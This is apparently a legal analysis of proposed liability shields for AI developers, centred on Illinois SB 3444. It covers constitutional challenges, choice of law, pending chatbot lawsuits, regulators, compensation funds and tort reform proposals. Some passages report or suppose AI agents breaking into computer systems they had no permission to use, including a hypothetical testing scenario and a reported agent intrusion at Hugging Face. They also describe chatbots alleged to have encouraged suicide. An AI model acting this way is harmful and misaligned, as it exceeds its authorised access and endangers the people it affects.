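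These decisions protect the jury's role in a claim that exists. SB 3444 would remove the negligence claim, and a jury could still decide disputed facts such as whether the developer was reckless. An Illinois court could therefore reason as Wisconsin's did in *Wren*. No Illinois decision settles the point, but it would be odd for the courts to allow the legislature to raise the fault standard under one clause of the constitution and forbid it under another.

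Illinois courts are more likely to strike down a damages cap than a ban on negligence claims, because the state's supreme court struck down caps on noneconomic damages in *Best* and *Lebron*. If the legislature chose the $500,000 cap, the victims would probably get it overturned and recover the full $480 million. A legislature that wants a lasting shield therefore has a reason to choose the ban, even though it is harsher on victims.

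### Illinois: special legislation

The victims' strongest argument would be that the bill is special legislation. Illinois courts apply rational-basis review to such challenges, and they are willing to imagine good reasons that the legislature never gave.

The closest recent case is *Doe v. Lyft, Inc.*, decided by the Illinois Appellate Court in 2020. A woman ordered a Lyft home in 2017, fell asleep, and was sexually assaulted by the driver. Under the common law, taxi companies and other "common carriers" are responsible even for crimes their drivers commit against passengers, but a 2014 Illinois statute declared that ride-hailing companies are not common carriers. Two of the three judges upheld the exemption. They thought the legislature could have wanted to help a new industry grow, and could have concluded that passengers were safer because the app showed them the driver's picture and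 license plate before the ride. Presiding Justice Gordon dissented because he thought that relying on part-time amateur drivers called for more responsibility from the companies.

AI developers could also argue that they are a growing industry, but the exemption in *Lyft* removed only one theory of liability. The woman's claims that the company was careless in hiring and supervising the driver went ahead, whereas SB 3444 would remove the equivalent claims against a developer.

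The *Lyft* judges also had to distinguish *Grasse v. Dealer's Transport* (1952). Under the law in that case, an employee injured at work by an outsider could lose the right to sue, depending on whether the outsider was covered by the workers' compensation act. The Illinois Supreme Court struck the law down because the employee's rights depended on a "fortuitous circumstance". The *Lyft* judges thought their case was different because the passenger had chosen a Lyft over a taxi. The plant's neighbors made no such choice, and under SB 3444 their right to sue depends on how many other people the gas reached, so their position is much closer to that of the employee in *Grasse*.

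The state would answer that insurers may refuse to cover disasters, but that risk justifies a limit on liability better than a complete bar. The answer also fits poorly with the bill's definition of a protected developer. A company that spent more than $100 million on computing for one model would be immune, while a smaller company whose model caused the same accident would owe $480 million, even though the larger one is better able to pay. The state also could not reuse its main justification in *Bilyk*, that taxpayers help pay for public transit.

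Rational-basis review does not require a law to be well designed, so the state could still win. But Illinois courts have enforced this clause more strictly than most. In *Best*, the Illinois Supreme Court described the hallmark of an invalid classification as its "arbitrary application to similarly situated individuals without adequate justification". In *Grace v. Howlett* (1972), the court struck down a law under which an accident victim's recovery depended on whether the driver at fault was using the car for business. It rejected the defense that reform can proceed one step at a time. SB 3444 would have roughly even odds of surviving.

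### The same text in Arizona, Oregon and Wisconsin

Arizona's courts would almost certainly strike the shield down. *Roebuck* held that the legislature may not limit people injured by ordinary negligence to claims for more serious misconduct, and SB 3444 does that. The developer could argue that a claim against an AI company has no basis in the law of 1912, but in *Hazine* the court protected a strict product liability claim, which is also modern.

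A damages cap would do no better, because under the same clause the amount recovered "shall not be subject to any statutory limitation", as Jang quotes it. A full court might not change course, even though only five of its seven justices took part in *Roebuck*. Beene's opinion notes that one of the other two, Maria Elena Cruz, joined the court later, and she had written the appeals court's ruling in Roebuck's favor.

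Oregon's courts would probably strike it down too. The developer would argue that victims can still sue for recklessness, so the law only narrows their remedy. Under *Horton*, the court would weigh that change against the legislature's reasons, and SB 3444 has no section explaining its purpose. The victims would also get nothing in return, which counted heavily against the state in *Busch* and *Crandall*. The $500,000 cap would leave each victim half of the $4 million, compared with about a quarter in *Busch*, which might help the developer a little.

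Wisconsin's courts would probably uphold both laws, since *Wren* and *Mayo* support that result. The main uncertainty is the state's remedy clause, which neither ruling settles.

### Whose law applies

An Illinois statute protects a developer only if the court hearing the case applies Illinois law. Each state has its own rules for deciding which state's law applies. Many follow the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, under which the law of the place of injury governs a personal injury claim unless another state has a stronger connection to the dispute. Some states simply apply the law of the place where the injury happened.

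Illinois follows the Restatement. In *Townsend v. Sears, Roebuck* (2007), a Michigan family sued Sears in Illinois, where the company had its headquarters, after a riding mower ran over their young son at home. The Illinois Supreme Court applied Michigan law because the injury happened there and the family's reasons for preferring Illinois law were not strong enough.

Suppose the chemical plant stands near the state line, and the gas injures 80 people in Illinois and 40 in a neighboring state that has no shield. The 40 could expect a court to apply their own state's negligence law, and they would recover $160 million. The 80 would get nothing if SB 3444 is valid. Their injuries alone would not reach the bill's threshold for "critical harm," but the definition has no geographic limit, so they would lose their claims because people in another state were also hurt.

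The US Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the laws of the others, but that would not help the developer much. In *Pacific Employers Insurance v. Industrial Accident Commission* (1939), an engineer from Massachusetts was injured on a temporary assignment in California. Massachusetts law made the state's compensation scheme his only remedy. The US Supreme Court let California apply its own law, because a state does not have to set aside its own statutes in favor of another state's for events within its borders.

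The Illinois victims might try suing in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, but that may not work either. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), a man exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma later moved to California and sued there. The California Supreme Court applied an Oklahoma time limit that barred his claim against the manufacturer. It reasoned that Oklahoma had an interest in limiting liability for business activity there, even for a company based elsewhere. A California court might apply the Illinois shield to Illinois injuries for the same reason.

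A state shield therefore mostly protects a developer against claims from that state's residents and others hurt there. A model used nationwide can injure people in all fifty states, so one state's shield covers only a small part of the risk, and the developer must still plan for negligence suits elsewhere.

### The same words in a federal statute

If Congress passed SB 3444's text, choice of law would no longer matter, and the 40 victims across the state line would also lose their $160 million. Arguments based on the Illinois, Arizona and Oregon constitutions would fail too.

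The remaining challenges look weak. Selling access to AI models nationwide is plainly interstate commerce. The bill does not order state legislatures to do anything, so it raises no commandeering problem. It leaves recklessness claims in place, as Connecticut's law did in *Silver v. Silver*. The threshold of 100 victims is arbitrary, but so was the nuclear liability limit that the Supreme Court upheld in *Duke Power*. The nuclear limit capped a large payment, while the AI threshold determines whether victims get anything, but that difference probably would not persuade a court applying rational-basis review to strike down the bill.

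The victims' best argument would be that due process requires a substitute for a claim that the legislature takes away, a question *New York Central Railroad v. White* left open. The developer would reply that Congress had not taken away the whole claim. Congress could also reduce the legal risk by protecting developers only for conduct after the law takes effect. SB 3444 does not address this, but the RISE Act (*Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*), the federal bill on professional tools, would apply only to acts and omissions on or after its effective date. The RISE Act would not protect the developer in this example, because no licensed professional was using the agent to serve a client.

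A shield with federal review and compensation would be even more durable. Suppose an agency had to approve a model's safeguards before release, states could not impose different ones, and developers paid into a $300 million fund that compensated victims without proof of fault. Each of the 120 victims would receive $2.5 million. That is less than the $4 million they might win in court, but a victim with an even chance of proving negligence could expect only $2 million on average. The exchange gets worse for victims as their number grows. If the gas had injured 1,000 people, each would receive $300,000, unless Congress added money as it promised to do for nuclear accidents.

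This design resembles the one the Supreme Court upheld in *Duke Power*. The fund provides the substitute that *White* might require. Agency approval weakens the objection that the shield encourages carelessness, as licensing did in *Duke Power*. If Congress included a suitable preemption clause, approval would also give the developer a separate preemption defense, as in *Riegel* and *Durnell*.

A state could copy the fund, though courts would be less certain to uphold it. In his partial dissent in *Lebron*, Justice Karmeier suggested that Illinois could replace malpractice suits with a claims system like workers' compensation, according to Parness. Victims would object that such a system deprives them of a jury. An Illinois appellate court noted in 2013 that the state supreme court had allowed mandatory arbitration of uninsured motorist claims because a statute had created them. Negligence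 claims come from the common law, so that precedent would not settle the jury objection. In Arizona the legislature would probably have to let victims choose between the fund and a lawsuit.

### Did the developer meet the conditions?

Victims who cannot defeat the shield can still argue that the developer did not qualify for it. The Illinois bill requires a developer to have "adhered to" its published safety protocol before releasing the model. Suppose the protocol promised four weeks of testing on agents and the company did two to meet a launch date. The developer would argue that it had substantially complied, or that two more weeks would not have revealed the problem. The second argument is weak because the bill, unlike the RISE Act's rule on late updates, does not require victims to show that the breach caused their injuries.

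However, the developer writes the protocol, and two weeks of testing might well have satisfied a promise of "appropriate testing before release". Precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, so the condition discourages the detail that would be most useful to the public.

A developer that qualifies through a federal agreement or the European Union's requirements may not have to show that it followed its protocol, because the bill deems it to have complied with the whole subsection that contains the conditions. That subsection also requires that the developer not have caused the harm recklessly. Because of this careless wording, a developer could argue that its federal agreement protects it even if it was reckless. A court would probably reject this reading, because avoiding recklessness is a limit on the shield and not a filing requirement.

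Redactions would cause further disputes. If the developer blacked out the whole section on testing as "proprietary information", the victims could argue that it had not really published a protocol. They could also ask the court to make the company hand over the full version, which judges often do on condition that the lawyers keep it confidential. The court would then have to decide whether the safe harbor required the developer to follow the public version or the full one. The full version makes more sense, since otherwise a company could escape a promise by hiding it.

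Audits under SB 315, Illinois's new safety law, might give victims some of the evidence they need. An auditor's finding that a company had skipped a promised test would be very useful, if victims could obtain it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from January 2028 large developers must also publish frameworks on ten topics, including review before deployment. Oddly, the provision of SB 3444 that accepts compliance with another state's safety law does not mention Illinois's own.

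### When does ignoring an evaluation become reckless?

In the original example, the developer never ran the test, which is ordinary carelessness. Suppose instead that it ran the test, and in 3 of 1,000 trials the agent broke into a system it had no permission to use. If the engineers concluded that the test software was faulty, they made a mistake, perhaps a bad one, but did not knowingly accept the danger. Suppose, however, that the engineers understood the result and told executives that customers would run the agent a million times, which at that rate would mean about 3,000 break-ins. If the executives released the model anyway, a jury could find them reckless.

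Real cases are likely to be less clear. One employee might know about the result while another decides to release the model, or a failure might appear in an automated log that nobody reads. The court would have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. SB 3444 does not define "recklessly", and a judge who read it to cover dangers the company should have known about would expose many more developers to liability.

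The protocol could help the victims prove what the developer knew. It must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify a critical risk, but it needs only an "illustrative summary" of what the developer "may" do when a model reaches one. If a model reaches a threshold and the developer does nothing, the developer has arguably still followed its protocol, but the victims have strong evidence that it knew about the danger. Developers would therefore have a legal reason to set their thresholds high.

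If a court makes victims prove recklessness, they will need the company's internal records. To get them, they must first survive an early motion to dismiss and reach discovery, when each side must hand over documents. Alleging that the company "must have known" might not be enough to survive that motion.

### How long an answer takes

Robin Roebuck waited five years and five months after his injury for the Arizona Supreme Court to rule that he could sue for negligence, and he still had to prove his case. Part of the delay came from arguments over what the shield covered. Justia's *Arizona Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* explains that the trial judge first let the case continue because Roebuck might have been receiving heart treatment, then ruled for the clinic after the parties exchanged evidence. J.R. Gustafson's parents spent longer in court. J.R. died in March 2016, the Pennsylvania Supreme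 Court ruled against the family nine years later, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

A case can also end without a ruling on the exemption, as when the woman who sued Lyft settled in 2022 before the Illinois Supreme Court could decide, according to Capitol News Illinois. The outlet's *Lawmakers look to end ‘common carrier’ exemption for ride-share companies* reports that the state senate later voted to end the exemption starting in January 2024.

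Delay can lower what victims accept in a settlement. If the 120 victims had an even chance of defeating the shield and collecting $480 million in five years, that prospect would be worth about $188 million today at a 5 percent discount rate. People with urgent medical bills might accept much less. A shield can therefore save a developer a lot of money even if a court would eventually strike it down.

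Illinois law offsets some of this. Since 2021, plaintiffs who win personal injury cases there have been entitled to 6 percent annual interest from the date of filing, for up to five years, and *Cotton* upheld the rule. If the developer made no settlement offer and lost after five years, it would owe another $144 million. A serious offer in the first year would reduce that amount, because interest would then apply only to the part of the judgment above the offer.

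### Durability ratings

The ratings below are inferences from the case law, since no court has considered any of these designs. They cover only constitutional challenges. A developer can still lose the protection of even the most durable shield by failing to meet one of its conditions.

| Design | Durability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 in Illinois | Uncertain | Courts have allowed higher fault standards, but the 100-victim threshold may be special legislation |
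| SB 3444's text in Arizona | Very low | *Roebuck* forbids replacing negligence claims with claims for worse conduct |
| SB 3444's text in Oregon | Low | Victims get nothing in return for the lost claim |
| SB 3444's text in Wisconsin | High | The legislature may suspend the common law, though the remedy clause is untested |
| $500,000 cap in Illinois | Very low | The state's supreme court struck down similar caps in *Best* and *Lebron* |
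| $500,000 cap in Arizona | Very low | The constitution forbids limits on the amount recovered |
| $500,000 cap in Oregon | Low for injured survivors | *Busch* struck down a cap of the same size |
| $500,000 cap in Wisconsin | High | *Mayo* upheld a cap under a deferential test |
| Federal statute with SB 3444's text | High | State constitutions do not apply, and recklessness claims survive |
| RISE Act | High | It keeps recklessness claims and covers only later conduct |
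| Federal statute with agency review and a fund | Very high | *Duke Power* upheld a similar exchange for nuclear accidents |

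## Who can hold a developer to account if the shield stands?

No liability shield for AI developers is in force, so people who blame a chatbot for an injury are suing under ordinary tort law and consumer protection statutes. Their cases show which claims a shield could take away.

### The suits already filed

The first prominent case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in Florida after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The chatbot allegedly made sexual remarks to him and asked whether he was planning to kill himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, mainly for negligence and defective design.

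In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims in *Garcia* proceed. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, she found it plausible that the defendants owed a duty of care because the risks of a chatbot that imitates a person were foreseeable. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle *Garcia* and four other cases (Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). No jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, so it is one trial judge's view at a stage when courts assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

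*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, was the first known wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT began as their son Adam's homework assistant and became his "suicide coach". Courthouse News reported that they brought seven claims, including negligence, product liability and failure to warn. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped their case with about a dozen similar ones so one court could handle the shared evidence and legal questions (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). The families were still litigating in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). One of the newer plaintiffs is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

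Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot. Families of people killed or injured in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not report her to the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it had no way of knowing the shooter's intentions and no legal obligation to alert anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

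State governments have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) includes claims of deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence and strict liability for defective design. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it could encourage violence and suicide. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that they mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. That July, an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging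 Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test.

OpenAI answered that it has built protections for young users and will keep improving them. Its spokesperson said the company wanted AI policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Illinois's SB 3444 would affect almost none of these suits, because each concerns far fewer than 100 victims. The RISE Act would not apply to them either, since no licensed professional was using the chatbot to serve a client. A shield as broad as the gun industry's would end most of the negligence claims. Florida's gross negligence count and the counts about what OpenAI told consumers might survive.

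### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided, so whether it covers a chatbot's answer depends on who provided that answer. The user writes the prompt and the training data comes from many authors, but the model produces the wording. *Defamation by chatbot*, a commentary in the Daily Journal, observed that no court had explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI output.

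Two suits over fraudulent investment ads on Facebook show how the distinction works. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defense because the company's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the ads. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained about the algorithm that spread the ads, and the defense succeeded. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court later dismissed *Bouck* anyway because federal securities law preempted it.

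The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity when plaintiffs allege that an AI tool materially contributed to unlawful content, at least at the motion to dismiss. Developers still have a plausible argument for immunity when a chatbot repeats a passage from someone else's website nearly word for word, but a much weaker one when it composes advice for a particular user.

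Even without Section 230, a plaintiff must prove an ordinary claim. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over a false statement by ChatGPT. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google because its chatbot had allegedly made false accusations of sexual assault against him. She applied ordinary defamation precedents and postponed the questions specific to AI (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)).

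The First Amendment could give developers a broader defense. If chatbot output is protected speech, most tort claims over it, including negligence, would probably fail unless the output met the Supreme Court's demanding test for inciting violence. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a think tank commentary, argues for that protection. In *Garcia*, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", but she did not rule out doing so later in the case. OpenAI has raised the defense in the Florida State litigation. The widow of a man killed in the shooting there replied in October 2026 that free speech cannot excuse the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

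A win for developers on this point would work like a liability shield that no legislature enacted or could repeal. It would matter less for accidents like the one at the hypothetical chemical plant, because breaking into a computer is conduct, not speech. It would matter a great deal if a chatbot explained how to make a weapon, because the harmful output would be text. The states' claims about safety marketing would be the least vulnerable to this defense, because the Constitution does not protect false advertising.

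### Suits for recklessness, and other defendants

Suits for recklessness would survive both SB 3444 and the RISE Act, but the evidence is mostly in the company's own files.

The gun industry provides the most encouraging example. The Sandy Hook families sued in 2014 and settled for $73 million in 2022. The settlement allowed their lawyers to publish the thousands of pages of internal documents they had obtained. But the suit took more than seven years, and it relied on the exception for unlawful marketing, so the families did not have to prove recklessness.

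Florida's complaint shows how a plaintiff can allege knowledge before seeing a company's files. It draws on a magazine investigation based on more than a hundred interviews and quotes an OpenAI executive's diary, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. It alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings from its own scientists and that Altman personally pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. But the diary passages are about money, and a plaintiff would need similar material about a specific danger.

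This route depends on a documentary record. Companies that test little leave few documents, and a settlement can end a case before its documents become public.

Victims can also sue companies that the shield does not cover. In the chemical plant example, they could sue the logistics company that left the agent unsupervised and perhaps the plant's operator. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, says that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. Under SB 3444, a customer that paid the victims might be unable to recover any of the money from the developer, even if the model was mostly to blame.

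A state shield cannot block a federal claim, so victims of an agent's intrusion might turn to the federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under that law. Techdirt points out that deciding which person is the hard part. The statute also requires intent or knowledge for the main offenses and expressly excludes suits over the negligent design of software, so it would rarely help against a careless developer.

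A court can also act before a disaster happens. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her. Within about a week a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The protection SB 3444 would give developers from being "held liable" for harms probably would not prevent an order like this one. Unlike this woman, though, a future victim of a model's hidden flaw could not identify the danger or a dangerous user in advance.

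### State attorneys general

An attorney general enforcing a consumer protection law usually does not need to prove that anyone was injured. Florida's statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and counts a violation as willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. That is close to a negligence standard. A state could therefore penalize a developer for carelessly overstating its product's safety, even if a shield required injured people to prove recklessness.

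Social media companies, which Section 230 protects, have paid far more to states than to individual victims so far. In March 2026 one jury awarded about $6 million to a woman who said the platforms had addicted her, and another ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million in civil penalties (JURIST's *Meta settles first lawsuit over harm to children's mental health* (2026)). In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children, as Levy reports. Many of those states had sued in 2023, so their coordinated case took about three years.

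In the federal litigation against Meta, the judge allowed claims that some of the platform's features were unfair or unconscionable but held that Section 230 limited what the state attorneys general could pursue. A developer could try to use SB 3444 in the same way, although a penalty for lying about safety is arguably not liability for a critical harm. Congress may be more tolerant of state enforcement. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud and consumer protection (Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026)).

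Consumer law is also poorly suited to preventing catastrophes. Some of the October suits ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). A judge may well doubt that a law against misleading consumers allows such an order. The order is easier to connect to marketing if the company promised safe development.

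Politics and money affect which cases states bring. All but one of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, while 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa hired a private law firm for its OpenAI investigation on a contingent fee, which Blankinship, the state's chief deputy attorney general, called cost effective. A contingent fee lets a small office take on a large company, but the firm profits most from cases that produce large payments, and these do not always involve the most dangerous conduct.

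Penalties normally go to the state, though a legislature or settlement can direct some of the money to victims. Consumer statutes often allow restitution, but this is usually a refund of what customers paid, which wouldn't cover a lifetime of medical care.

### Federal and European regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices throughout the country. Facebook had Section 230's protection when it agreed in 2019 to pay the FTC $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. The money went to the Treasury. Two years later, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its main injunction power to get money back for consumers. The FTC still has narrower ways to obtain refunds, but it cannot obtain compensation for bodily injury.

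The United States has no agency that must approve frontier models before release the way the FDA must approve drugs. In its framework, the White House also prefers to rely on existing agencies rather than create a new AI regulator. Those agencies can enforce only the duties Congress has given them, and few of those duties concern the dangers that SB 3444 covers.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American shield affects these powers. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, the social network, €120 million under a separate law on online platforms, although Section 230 protects X in the United States.

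A European order could change a model that Americans also use, since keeping separate versions is expensive. But a company can instead withhold the product from Europe, and the fines do not compensate anyone.

### Compensation pools

Three federal compensation pools accompany liability shields, and their records differ enormously.

| Pool | Who pays | Size or payments | What victims must show |
|---|---|---|---|
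| Nuclear accidents | Reactor operators and their insurers | About $16 billion available per accident | Injury from the accident; in a major accident, no proof of negligence |
| Vaccine injuries | A tax of 75 cents per disease prevented on each dose | More than $5 billion to about 12,000 petitioners by 2025 | An injury on an official list, or proof that the vaccine caused it |
| Pandemic countermeasures | Taxpayers | Fewer than 100 payments on roughly 14,000 COVID-19 claims by 2025 | Proof of a serious injury directly caused by the product |

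Under the nuclear scheme, each power plant site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operator of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly installments. Operators therefore have a financial reason to care about safety at one another's plants. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident. No accident has yet required the operators' contributions, so the larger part of the fund is untested.

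An AI pool on this model would have far fewer contributors. If five developers shared a $16 billion obligation equally, each would owe about $3.2 billion. The companies could probably afford that today, but one might fail in the same crisis that triggered the payments.

The vaccine program makes causation easier to prove by using an official table of injuries. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. The table relies on decades of medical data. Nobody has comparable data on AI, and a drafter would struggle to define an injury "caused by AI" in advance. The program also caps awards for pain and suffering at $250,000, a limit Congress set in 1986 and has not raised.

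The pandemic program, which accompanies the PREP Act, has a fund but pays almost nobody. Claimants must apply within one year of receiving the product. The program pays a death benefit and the medical costs and lost income that other sources don't cover, but nothing for pain. Claimants can't appeal to a court. Defenders of a shield could point to either program as a substitute for tort claims, so a fund's terms matter more than its existence.

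### Insurers

Before anyone is hurt, insurers can influence a company by charging careless customers more, requiring tests or refusing coverage. Insurers in the nuclear industry's pool inspect plants. Compulsory insurance would also guarantee at least some money for victims.

A shield weakens this influence. An insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so if the developer owes nothing for negligence, the insurer has little reason to pay for audits of the developer's safety work. SB 3444 would remove this influence for the largest accidents but keep it for smaller ones.

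Insurers may not want to cover AI developers. Within days of the September 11 attacks, they withdrew much of the airlines' coverage for terrorism and war, and the government had to provide it. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and the industry's main supplier of standard policy wording prepared exclusions for generative AI. Insurers are good at pricing frequent, unrelated accidents such as car crashes. They have no loss history for frontier models, and one flaw in a model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

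### Liability abroad

An American shield does not bind foreign courts, and the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make EU courts more attractive to victims. The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. A person injured in the EU must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but need not prove negligence. Damages are not capped, and a contract cannot exclude liability.

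To address the secrecy problem, the directive also lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. A judge may also presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules would help someone suing over a model whose behavior even its developer cannot fully explain.

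The limits are substantial. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for damage to property used exclusively for business. Software that was already on the market stays under the 1985 directive, whose application to software was disputed. Free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A company can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge at the time. Developers will rely heavily on this defense, although member states may restrict it. The Commission has also withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made negligence suits over AI easier.

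Foreign courts have already issued orders that Section 230 prevents in America. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Austria could require Facebook to remove defamatory posts about a politician, and it did not rule out a worldwide order. The politician got a removal order, which helps against defamation but would not help someone with a physical injury.

Most victims must sue where they were hurt or where the company is based, so people living near an Illinois chemical plant could not ordinarily use European law. Collecting on a foreign judgment can also be difficult, because an American court may refuse to enforce one that conflicts with local policy. This problem matters less if the developer has offices and customers in Europe.

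### Repealing the shield

A legislature can repeal a shield, but usually too late to help the people whose injuries prompted the repeal. New York repealed its pandemic shield, and an appeals court held that the repeal did not revive claims over care given before it.

Repeal is rare at the federal level. Congress has kept the gun shield since 2005 despite repeated bills to end it. In 2018 it narrowed Section 230 to allow more suits and prosecutions over online sex trafficking. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, found that prosecutors had used the new criminal offense only once. A disaster would put much more pressure on Congress, but after September 11 Congress responded to that pressure by giving the airlines a new shield.

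An expiry date would shift the burden to the industry, which would have to persuade lawmakers to renew the shield. Renewal would also be a chance to examine how many claims the shield had blocked.

### What tort law cannot do without a shield

Removing every shield would still leave two problems. The first is that a catastrophe can cost more than the developer has. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $50 million. Society would gain from a $200 million safeguard that eliminated the risk, but the developer would lose $150 million on average by paying for it. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof".

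A high valuation does not solve this. Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's at more than $850 billion, but that figure is an estimate of future profits, and much of it could disappear on the day of the disaster.

The other problem is proving causation. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with help from a chatbot, the victims must show that the attack would not have happened, or would have been less severe, without that help. The developer will argue that textbooks contained the same information and that the terrorist's crime was the real cause. Chat logs may help if they exist, but the developer may have none for open-weight models, which users run on their own computers. Suicide cases are similarly difficult because, as the AEI commentary notes, many factors influence a suicide.

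### What RAND and Gabriel Weil propose

In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a RAND report, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey concluded that developers who fail to take adequate precautions already face substantial liability under American tort law, but that it is uncertain how courts will rule when others misuse or modify a model. They advised developers to adopt the industry's leading safety practices to reduce both the danger and the legal risk, and suggested that lawmakers could clarify the rules.

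This program is modest and works best where the industry's leading practices are good. Courts can find that a whole industry was careless, but plaintiffs will have trouble proving it when the only experts on frontier models work for the defendants or their competitors. Clarifying the rules also does not help if the company cannot pay.

Weil, the law professor who criticized SB 3444, starts from that problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. He also wants compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases to account for catastrophes that nobody could pay for.

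In the example above, the developer expects to pay only $50 million of the $1 billion in expected damage. If the same flaw is likely to cause ten smaller accidents that the company can afford, a court would spread the other $950 million across them by adding $95 million in punitive damages to each award. The company would then expect to pay the full cost of the risk, and the $200 million safeguard would be worth buying.

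The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, the extra damages fall from $95 million to $950,000 per accident, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures. Most states allow punitive damages only for conduct much worse than negligence. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993) helps Weil's argument because it allowed courts to consider the harm that a defendant's conduct might have caused. But his proposal also requires smaller accidents to happen first, and a model might cause a catastrophe without warning.

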